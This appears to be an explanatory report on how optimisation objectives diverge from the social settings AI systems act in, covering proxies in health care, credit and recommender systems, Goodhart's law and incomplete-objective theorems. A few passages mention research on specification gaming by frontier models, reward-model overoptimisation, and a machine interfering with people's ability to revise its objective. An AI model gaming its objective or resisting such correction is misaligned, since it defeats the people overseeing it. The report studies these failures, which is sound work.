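# The gap between what an AI system optimises and the social world it acts on

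## What a problem formulation contains and what it leaves out

Many AI systems work by optimisation. They either pick the available option that scores best on some quantity, or get their behaviour from a training process that searched for high scores. People first have to turn a loose purpose, such as "show viewers something good", into a task that a computer can work on. They choose an objective, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise, as well as which actions to allow, what limits to set, what data to use and how far ahead to look. Together these choices make up the problem formulation.

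The people, firms and institutions around the system act whether or not the formulation represents them. Viewers get bored, film-makers copy whatever is popular, and judges overrule recommendations they distrust. This behaviour and how it changes over time make up the domain dynamics. An action's consequences in the formulation can therefore differ from its consequences in the setting where the system acts, and this difference is the gap. Computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists have studied it, often under different names.

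### The parts of the problem

The mathematics has few parts. In the notation that Boyd and Vandenberghe use in *Convex Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, the general problem is:

minimise f₀(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and gᵢ(x) = 0

Here x is the decision variable, the thing to choose, such as a flight schedule, a set of trades or the next video. The function f₀ is the objective. The other functions are constraints, and the values of x that satisfy all of them form the feasible set. To maximise a quantity, one minimises its negative. The method appeals because, as Boyd and Vandenberghe put it, you "say what you want, not how to get it".

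Training a model can be formulated in the same way. In the simplest case, fitting a straight line to data points, the decision variables are the slope and the intercept, every pair of real numbers is feasible, and the objective is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between the line's predictions and the data. Training a neural network involves the same three parts, with far more decision variables.

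Filling in these parts discards information. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) gives the example of a public transport model that represents a bus by its capacity, route and fuel level. A haulier planning deliveries may assume that each truck covers a fixed number of miles per gallon, so that it does not have to measure speed, traffic lights and fuel grade. Even calling x a decision variable assumes that somebody controls it. A model that treats a regulatory fine as a single dollar figure leaves out the bureaucratic process that produces fines. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) adds a part that textbooks tend to leave implicit, the problem scope, which sets the limits in subject, time and space on what is considered. In its hypothetical example, a company assigns time slots at the water cooler to cut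 waiting. The queue shrinks, but people also have fewer chance conversations, which the model did not include.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error over a sequence of steps, needs more terms. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains them for policymakers. The state is a summary of the situation that is complete enough to predict what happens next. The system receives an observation, which may show only part of the state, and takes an action. It then gets a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule for choosing actions based on observations. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Engineers often call this function "the dynamics" even when it only approximates the real system, which makes the gap between the two easy to overlook.

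The system seeks the policy with the highest total reward, and designers commonly weigh early rewards more heavily than late ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. The horizon is how far into the future consequences count, and the designer has to set it. A longer one isn't always better. Gilbert and colleagues describe a self-driving car that, on too short a horizon, slams on its brakes just before each stop sign. On too long a horizon it might crawl along well below the speed limit to save fuel for congestion miles ahead.

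### A video app with two videos

Gilbert and colleagues also describe a hypothetical video app that plays a video as soon as the user opens it and another whenever the user skips or reaches the end. The action is the choice of the next video, the observations are the user's history of watching and skipping, and a natural reward is total watch time.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a video app chooses between two videos for one viewer. The viewer would watch video A for 10 minutes and later rate it 8 out of 10, but would watch video B for 14 minutes and rate it 4. The feasible set is {A, B} and the objective f is minutes watched, so f(A) = 10, f(B) = 14, and the app plays B. The ratings are not part of the problem, so the app would still play B if they were 10 and 0. Watch time is a proxy for something harder to measure, as objectives often are.

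A longer horizon captures the viewer's regret only if regret affects how much they watch later. Suppose a viewer who sees A comes back the next day for another 10 minutes, while a viewer who sees B stays away. Over two days A earns 20 minutes and B earns 14, so the app now plays A. But if the viewer of B returns out of habit and watches another 14 minutes, B leads by 28 minutes to 20, a wider margin than after one day.

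The formulation also leaves out how other people respond to the app. People who make videos see which ones it promotes and may make more like them. A rival app may respond with a still more absorbing feed, prompting the first app's owners to respond in turn. The formulation also omits the viewer's next month (sleep, mood, what they come to enjoy), which is beyond its time horizon. Even with a longer horizon, some of these effects would not show up in the viewing history.

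### What counts as the gap

Any action a has certain consequences inside the formulation, M(a), and others in the real setting, W(a). The gap for that action is the difference between M(a) and W(a). For video B, M(B) is 14 minutes of watching. W(B) is those 14 minutes, a viewer who thinks the time badly spent, and whatever creators and rivals do next. A system can predict everything in its formulation perfectly and still have a large gap, as it does here, where the forecast of 14 minutes was exactly right.

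The difference can arise because a formulation leaves something out, or because it includes something but wrongly treats it as fixed. For example, it may assume that this viewer's appetite for videos like B stays the same however many the app plays.

Most gaps are harmless. The bus model omits the colour of the seats, for example, but including it wouldn't improve any route. A gap matters when including the missing consequences would change which action is best, and deciding what is best takes a value judgement that the definition doesn't supply. If nobody cared how viewers rated their evening, playing B would not be a fault. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) discuss a related "sociotechnical gap" in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, which is the distance between the social outcomes people intend for a system and those it achieves. One difference is that the gap described here is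 measured from the formulation, whatever anyone intended. The economic concept of an externality, which Nokhiz and colleagues apply to optimisation, is also close. But an externality is usually a cost or benefit to a third party, and the viewer who regrets video B is the app's own customer.

Three other failures can look like the gap from outside, and they call for different repairs.

An optimiser may miss its optimum. Large problems are often too hard to solve exactly. The local search methods used to train neural networks, Boyd and Vandenberghe note, give no information about how far the result falls short of the best one. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, lay out the standard accounting for a trained model:

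L(f̂) − L(f\*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error

L is the objective, here a loss to minimise; f̂ is the model that training produces, and f\* is the best possible model. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops short of the best solution, estimation error because the training data are only a sample of the world, and approximation error because the model is too limited in form to represent f\*. None of these errors can be negative, and Maier and colleagues argue that in practice none is ever zero. But L measures all three, so eliminating them in the video app would mean the viewer gets B every time. An optimiser that sometimes played A by mistake would serve this viewer better, so improving the optimiser can make the gap more harmful.

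A model may also learn a different goal from the one it was trained on. If a vision model is trained to recognise insects from pictures in which they sit among leaves, it may learn, as Maier and colleagues explain, to look for the leaves, and may then miss an insect on an unusual background. Spotting leaves and spotting insects earned the same score, so training did not favour one over the other. The video app would have this fault if it had learned to favour long videos because they happened to hold earlier viewers, and kept playing them to people who switched them off. Watch time would then fall and alert the designers to the problem, whereas the gap this report describes leaves the metric looking fine.

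Finally, the world changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the system. When schools close for the summer, teenagers watch more. That may make the app's forecasts less accurate, but playing B instead of A didn't cause it. A change is part of the gap if it would not have happened had the system acted differently, as when creators turn to outrage because the app rewards it.

These problems differ in their causes, and a real system can have all of them at once. Watch time might fall after a summer of bad recommendations for several reasons, and we can't tell them apart from the figure alone.

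### Where the framing comes from

The idea of examining a whole research field by asking how its formulations relate to the world comes from *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert, Lambert and Zick, 2021), which proposes four axes of inquiry. Value concerns what a field regards as a good system. Consensus concerns how its members reach agreement on risk, and whom they include. Failure covers what they do when a specification proves inadequate. Optimization, which here means more than the mathematics, covers how far the design in a problem formulation "matches the true domain dynamics" and who decides which of those dynamics are in scope.

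They applied the axes to three research communities. AI safety, in their account, worries about highly capable systems escaping human control. Fair machine learning studies discrimination by systems that classify people. Human-in-the-loop autonomy is their label for work on robots, vehicles and power grids that operate among people. In outline, the communities compare like this:

| Community | Value | Optimization | Consensus | Failure |
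|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | The system treats human preferences as unknown and learns them by watching what people do | Mechanism design | Experts forecast what AI will be able to do | Designers try to prove beforehand that the system will benefit people |
| Fair machine learning | The system meets a formal standard for sharing out benefits and harms | One-shot classification | Several disciplines argue it out, ideally with the people affected | People can challenge a decision and get the system revised |
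| Human-in-the-loop autonomy | The system stays under exact control while people act around it | Reachability | Regulators and companies certify designs | After a disturbance, the system reliably returns to the desired condition |

The self-driving car illustrates the optimisation column. In mechanism design, a branch of game theory, a designer first fixes the outcome and then arranges incentives so that self-interested players bring it about. A researcher taking this approach would model the entire roadway and create incentives for all its users, and would care little about how exactly they came to comply. Dean and colleagues see fair machine learning as one-shot classification, which takes a snapshot of the domain and aims to sort cases correctly. Its researchers might collect careful data on where and how automated cars crash and who should answer for it. Researchers in human-in-the-loop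 autonomy start from dynamics such as the laws of motion, following distances and human reactions. They then work out which states the car could reach from its current one, and have it steer so that a crash is never among them. In a companion paper, Andrus and colleagues describe a lane change that works this way. The car follows an assertive plan based on how drivers usually behave, and a reachability check takes over if nearby drivers start behaving unusually.

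Each approach leaves out something different. Incentives designed for a model of a roadway fail if real drivers respond to something else. A snapshot in time can't show what happens once people adjust to the classifications. Reachability analysis keeps one car from hitting another, but it treats the road as fixed. A city full of automated cars may change how much people drive and which roads the city builds.

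The comparison is an interpretation, not based on a count of papers, and it draws its picture of AI safety largely from a strand that was strong at Berkeley, where three of the four authors worked. That picture is also dated. In 2021 Dean and colleagues called AI safety "nascent" and noted that it had no independent conference. In February 2026 the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI held its second annual conference in Paris, as the German research centre DFKI reported. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Most are hands-on work with models, with interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), deliberate attacks and alignment training making up 72 per cent. Agent foundations, the theoretical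 strand closest to the 2021 picture, accounts for 37 papers out of 2,182.

Researchers now test AI systems for faults that used to be thought experiments. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests of frontier models in eight environments for actions that score well but that nobody wanted. The field's scope has also widened. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, has sections on labour markets and human autonomy, both of which are domain dynamics.

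The old portrait is still partly true on the point that matters most here, the use of evidence from deployed systems. Silva and Oduro found that 0.8 per cent of safety papers draw on such evidence, against 4.8 per cent of papers on AI ethics. The exact figure deserves little weight, because they read only titles and abstracts and much safety work appears outside these conferences. Their finding that only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people deserves less, since their definitions classify most such papers as ethics. But Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, reach a similar view on different grounds. They argue that many evaluations test a model alone, although companies deploy it in a chain of components that different organisations control. They imagine a case in which a test of the language model alone would have found nothing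 wrong. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot, a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a bought-in classifier labels the situation a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report on file.

### Five ways to draw the boundary badly

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), published two years before the four axes, describes five "traps" that designers fall into when they abstract away the social setting. The paper is about fair machine learning, and its running example is the risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

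The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which a goal such as fairness is supposed to hold. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three frames of increasing width. The algorithmic frame covers whether the model's outputs match the labels in the data. The data frame adds questions about the data themselves, such as whether the labels carry a racial bias. Only the sociotechnical frame includes the judge, who matters because the model's score is a recommendation that some judges follow, some ignore, and some override in a biased way.

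In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, so its recommendations show no disparity. The judge follows all the recommendations for one group but detains 20 of the 60 defendants recommended for release in the other, so the court releases 60 from one group and 40 from the other. The vendor's guarantee of no disparity still holds for the tool's recommendations, but not for the court's decisions, which determine who goes to jail.

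Suppose the designers then add a model of the judge, fitted to last year's decisions. They may still fall into the ripple effect trap, which is the failure to see that a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters. The judge made last year's decisions without a score. Once she has one, she may defer to it because it looks rigorous or resist it as a private company's intrusion, and her response may change over time. Defendants adjust too. COMPAS, a widely used tool, relied partly on a questionnaire, with questions such as how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested. Defendants can easily guess which answer helps them, and once they give it, the data no longer measure what the designers assumed.

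Values can shift along with behaviour. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven accepted reasons for punishing an offender, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score at sentencing is relevant to only one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets. They suggest, but did not measure, that this reason may crowd out the others because it has a number attached. Their claim that new tools feed existing power struggles has stronger support. When two similar hospitals each acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who would run the machines and interpret the results.

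Designers fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail, such as from hiring to criminal courts, or even from one court district to another. They fall into the formalism trap when they treat a formula as the whole of a concept like fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and which people rightly continue to dispute. They fall into the solutionism trap when they don't consider that the best answer may involve no new technology.

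Selbst and colleagues concede that designing for every social contingency is impossible. They advise drawing the boundary around at least one social element as well as the technical ones, and stating where it runs. Widening the boundary also creates problems. Laufer and colleagues point out that a more faithful model may be too hard to solve. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a longer horizon requires collecting more information about people. For example, an app that modelled its viewer's next month would have to monitor that viewer much more closely.

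The order of the questions therefore matters. Selbst and colleagues suggest considering the traps in reverse, asking first whether to build anything, then how the setting will respond, and last what the details of the frame should be. The video app's designers would have to ask whether the next video should start automatically before deciding how to choose it.

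## How a social goal becomes a measured target

An organisation that wants a predictive model starts with a broad aim, such as hiring good people. It then picks a target variable, the quantity the model will predict, and finds a dataset that records it for past cases. It also needs a loss function, a formula that scores how far each prediction falls from the recorded value. During training, the model learns only from the recorded values and the loss function, so the broad aim does not enter the calculation.

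Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, imagine an employer who wants personable sales staff. Nobody records how personable people are, so the employer may predict sales figures instead, which the company already tracks. A "good" applicant then means one with high predicted sales. The choice of target can disadvantage a group before anyone trains a model, because the group may score lower on the chosen quantity or the available data may predict it less well for them. The records may also be skewed. If police arrest people in some neighbourhoods more readily than in others, a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime will learn that pattern. Its accuracy figures won't reveal the problem, because the test data contain the same skew.

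### How lead quality became a credit score

Passi and Barocas watched people make such choices, whereas other accounts usually start from the finished model. From June to November 2017, one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company they call DataVector, and they gathered more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. A subsidiary, CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history. In the trade, each such person is called a lead.

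Brian, a project manager, wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. His colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some looked at a person's salary, and others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, then narrowed the question to whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

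The data scientists then looked for data on dealers' decisions and found very little. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, since they gained almost nothing by doing so. The data scientists declared the matching task impossible for the time being and told the business team to start collecting data on approvals.

Meanwhile, both teams settled on credit scores as a substitute, since these weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. Under American law, CarCorp could not obtain exact scores without each person's consent. It had approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads and hoped to fill in the rest with machine learning. But the ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped, with one using 476–525 and another 451–500. Business analysts suggested that the model predict only whether each person's score was above or below 500,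 because according to market research and trade wisdom, a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The target had changed from lead quality to financeability, then to a dealer's decision, then to a credit score, and finally to whether that score was above 500.

Many people had credit scores between 476 and 525, close to the cutoff of 500, and for them the data scientist Alex could do little better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postcode did not help. The company did not buy data from the credit bureau Experian because Alex could not tell beforehand whether they would improve the model. Two months later the company halted the project. Ron, a business analyst, attributed the failure to the borrowers, saying that people have good credit for one reason and bad credit for thousands. This explains why a model would struggle to sort people around 500, but it does not address whether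 500 was the right thing to predict.

The choice between the two formulations would have mattered to borrowers. Under matching, almost everyone has some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to approve them, but the system follows dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices. Under the cutoff, someone with a score of 480 may never reach a dealer at all, even if some dealers used to lend to such people, but dealers might consider applicants above 500 whom they would once have passed over. Passi and Barocas decline to call either formulation fairer, because the answer depends on whether one cares more about borrowers' opportunities or about dealers' biases. Nobody at the company debated the choice in those terms. They chose based on the available data, their price, and what the method could handle. The project never launched, so its effects on borrowers are hypothetical, though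 Passi and Barocas saw similar negotiations in several other projects.

The company must also choose a loss function. Suppose, using invented figures, that sending a dealer a lead it can't finance wastes $20 of staff time, while failing to send one it could finance forgoes $200 of profit. If the loss function counts both mistakes equally, the company will send only people with a better than even chance of approval. If it weights the mistakes by these amounts, the company will send anyone whose chance p satisfies 200p > 20(1 − p), or p above about 9 per cent. A person with a 30 per cent chance would therefore get a call from a dealer only under the second loss function, even though the target and the data are the same.

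Laufer and colleagues observe that designers sometimes choose a loss function because it is easy to compute with. A long-running example in recommender systems research is the use of squared error on star ratings, which treats the step from one star to two as equal to the step from four to five, although stars only put items in order. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) recalls that Xavier Amatriain objected to this in a 2011 blog post, and complains that most of the field still chases tiny performance gains and counts them as wins. The field has largely moved from predicting ratings to producing ranked lists, but in the paper's view the underlying assumptions have not changed much.

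### Values as objectives and as constraints

Laufer and colleagues sort the things that designers tend to neglect into six problems, which arise at different stages from modelling to use.

| Neglected problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified values | Designers omit a value or put it in the wrong part of the model | A shirt-maker minimises the cost of cloth and switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions |
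| Problematic decision boundaries | Designers separate decisions that affect one another | A city fixes its carpool lanes and then its tolls, though each changes how many people drive |
| Multiple agents | The objective serves only some of the people whom the decision affects | A board with no union members puts dividends ahead of pay |
| Mislabelling and mismeasurement | The measurements are noisy or biased | Portfolio software puts too much money into the assets whose returns are hardest to estimate |
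| Faulty solution steps | Modellers solve an easier problem and do not report how far off the answer might be | A firm calls a plan optimal when the plan solves only a simplified version of its problem |
| "Optimal" as justification | People take the optimum to be the right thing to do | An analyst adjusts the objective and limits until a decision already taken comes out on top |

CarCorp's problem was mostly mislabelling. Misspecified values are harder to spot, because a designer can include a value and still get very little of it. A value written as a constraint rules out some options but gives no reason to prefer any of the others. If a city requires a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats in each new tower, a developer who maximises profit will usually build exactly that number.

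Laufer and colleagues compare two ways of running a city's transport, both of which take money and access into account. A private operator maximises profit under a contract that guarantees some service to poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency maximises access within a budget.

An invented example shows how far apart the results can be. Let h be the daily hours of bus service in a poor neighbourhood. The rest of the network brings in $90,000 a day, and each hour of this service loses $5,000, so the daily surplus in thousands of dollars is 90 − 5h. The contract requires h ≥ 6. The private operator runs 6 hours and keeps $60,000. The public agency, which only has to break even, runs 18 hours and keeps nothing. Like the operator, the agency does only the minimum its constraint requires, but its constraint is on money rather than hours of service.

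The city could get 18 hours from the private operator by writing that constraint into the contract. The difference is who has to know the right number, and when. Suppose cheaper buses cut the loss to $4,500 an hour. The agency then runs 20 hours, while the operator still runs 6 and keeps another $3,000 a day. The operator's service improves only if someone reopens the contract. The effect also depends on a conflict between the two values, because the operator would run the extra hours without a contract if they made money.

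Not every value belongs in the objective, however. Laufer and colleagues remark that a car whose only objective was safety would stay parked. A value in the objective also has to be expressed as a number, such as the hours of service that the agency maximises. The agency could raise that number by running empty buses at three in the morning.

### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a bad target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so they use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of one widely used product, along with patients' medical records. Outside researchers seldom get to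 see all of these. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. Later writers, including Laufer and colleagues, have applied that figure to this one product.

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

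At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients at the same score also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so the main problem was the choice of cost as the target. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

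The health system spent about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues did not establish why, but other research suggests several reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the health system. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately must underestimate how ill Black patients are.

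To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. These figures, the study's best known, measure the size of the disparity but don't show what a better label would achieve. To test that, the team trained three new models in the same way on different targets and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3 per cent.

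| Target | Black share of the top 3 per cent | Share of all costs captured | Share of all chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The models otherwise looked similar, and each predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a designer comparing overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry. Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked patients at random within each score band.

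The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. By one measure, this cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

On the day the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, asking it to show that its software was not discriminatory or else stop using it. Their letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, objected to using past spending to decide who needs care now. According to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the company replied that its model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it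 was designed to do". This was true but did not address the regulators' objection to using spending to judge need.

Researchers have since used the case to test ways of catching a bad target early. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes auditing what the target measures, and for whom, before deployment, but adds that an audit can't settle everything in advance, since people offered a place may not take it up. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports a statistical method that identified the least biased of the three targets using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the data available. *Risk scores, label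 bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same programmes to study which risk factors a model should include as inputs. An input may improve a forecast of spending because it reflects poor access to care, and including it then makes the forecast a worse guide to need.

### Goodhart's law

Unlike the hospital's proxy, which was wrong from the start, other proxies work well until someone begins to optimise them. The economist Charles Goodhart observed this in British monetary policy in 1975. Stable statistical relationships between the money supply and the rest of the economy broke down when central bankers tried to use them to set policy. The popular version of Goodhart's law, which comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

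That version is too strong, since many targets remain informative, and it doesn't explain why a measure fails. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms of failure that behave differently enough to be worth separating.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Suppose a test score is the sum of ability and luck, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. People who score 20 points above the mean are then, on average, only 10 points above the mean in ability. Choosing the top scorers still selects abler people, but they are less able than their scores suggest. The problem is worse if luck occasionally takes extreme values, because the very highest scores may then be due almost entirely to luck. The portfolio software in the table above had this fault, because it selected the assets with the highest estimated returns, and those were the estimates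 with the largest errors.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but stops tracking it at extreme values. Someone who watches a video app for an hour is probably enjoying it more than someone who leaves after two minutes, but watching for fourteen hours doesn't imply great enjoyment.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, satisfied viewers may watch for longer, but a designer who increases viewing time by autoplaying the next video has not made anyone more satisfied.

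In adversarial Goodhart, other people have their own reasons to change the proxy. Some of CarCorp's borrowers reported their own credit scores. If they had learned that the company discarded everyone below 500, more of them would presumably have reported 510.

### What an incomplete objective can cost

According to Goodhart's law, a proxy may fail, but the law doesn't predict how badly. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result about how badly a proxy can fail when it includes only some of the things people care about.

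In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). A person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents limited resources, and C also rises with every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person cannot write down everything that matters, so they give a machine an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The machine then raises this objective as far as the constraint allows, and nobody interrupts it.

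Suppose the true value of two attributes, x and y, is √x + √y, the budget is x + y = 10, and the objective is x alone.

| x (the objective) | y | √x + √y (true value) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The objective improves at every step, but true value improves only until x = 5, because up to that point a unit of x is worth more than the unit of y it replaces. At x = 8 the machine has quadrupled its objective, while true value for the person has fallen back to its starting level. The last unit reduces true value the most, adding 0.16 through x and removing 1 through y. Someone who tested the system between x = 2 and x = 5 would have found that more optimisation increased true value.

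The table illustrates the first theorem, that every omitted attribute ends up at its floor if the process settles down. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result is unsurprising and need not be bad. If the floor is comfortable, little is lost. In the example, the value stops falling at 3.16, about a quarter below where it started, because y can't fall below zero.

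Their main theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no such limit. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising the incomplete objective will eventually bring utility down to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of the kind described, and for every method of optimising it, exactly when the set of states that are feasible and worth at least u is compact (here, closed and bounded) for each u. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or terrible.

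One way to satisfy the condition involves what they call sensitivity, the utility gained from an attribute per unit of resources spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. This assumes that utility and resource use are sums across attributes, and that the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never fall close to zero. Such diminishing returns are common, which makes the theorem worrying.

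The loss has no limit if we replace the square roots with (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ), keep the same budget, and let y go below zero, as trust can turn into hostility or savings into debt. True value is 1.99 at x = 5 and 1.00 at x = 10. It falls to −5.4 at x = 12, where y is −2, and to about −146 at x = 15. If y couldn't go below −2, true value would have stopped falling at −5.4. The size of the loss therefore depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall, which the objective doesn't include.

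Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, those two end up at about 7.1 each, the two omitted attributes end up at zero, and utility is about 14.1.

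How much of this applies to real systems depends on how well they fit the model's assumptions. The model assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources, whereas in reality a hospital that reduces infections may also please its patients and save money. It also assumes that the machine never runs out of ways to improve its score and that nobody changes the objective when things go wrong. The theorem shows that disaster is certain under these assumptions, but it doesn't establish how closely they match reality.

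Relaxing the assumptions suggests remedies. One is to forbid the machine from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain. This requires a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed. It can also be too cautious. In the square-root example, a machine that starts at x = 2 and may not change y can do nothing, so it misses the improvement to 4.47.

Another remedy is to keep revising the objective. If the machine never wastes resources, and the person always sets its objective to the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the moment, small enough steps are certain to help. At x = 2 the sensitivity of x is 0.35 and that of y is 0.18, so x is a good objective. At x = 5 the two are equal, and stopping there gives the best possible result in this example. The person only has to judge correctly what matters most now, without knowing the whole utility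 function. But the machine must not change the world faster than people can notice and respond, or interfere with their ability to revise its objective.

A similar rise and fall occurs in language models. Gao and colleagues (2022) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers, to imitate a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement. When they optimised answers against these models, the larger model's scores first rose and then fell. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites this experiment alongside work on limiting how hard a system optimises. In the square-root example, limiting optimisation would mean stopping near x = 5 without knowing the exact point at which to stop.

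### When a proxy is good enough

A practitioner may object that these criticisms apply to any proxy, and that every goal worth having is so hard to measure that a school or a hospital would need proxies even without computers. Economists have long accepted that contracts can't cover every eventuality, and people sign them anyway. Passi and Barocas agree that translations from goals to data are always imperfect, and do not blame CarCorp's staff for failing to find a perfect one. The repair in the hospital case also relied on a proxy, a count of chronic conditions. That count was a much better target than cost, though it comes from medical records and so misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people with poor access to doctors.

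The reply is right about proxies in general, but it doesn't settle whether a particular proxy is doing harm, which can be hard to see from the proxy itself. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) gives a mathematical example. A platform shows a user two items at a time, and the user picks one or leaves both. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items appeal enormously to a small fraction p of users and mildly put off the rest. The platform doesn't know at first who likes the niche items. Engagement counts how often users pick something, while utility measures how much they get out of their choice.

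If p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement is to always show everyone two popular items. A user who would love the niche item will usually pick a popular one if only popular items are shown, and engagement counts every pick equally, however much the user enjoys it. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each kind and switches to popular items once a user's choices suggest no taste for the niche. The comparison depends on δ, a discount factor like γ in reinforcement learning. At δ = 0, where only the first showing counts, the mixed policy has 10.6 per cent less engagement and 29.3 per cent more utility. At δ = 0.99, it has only 0.12 per cent less engagement and 53.4 per cent more utility.

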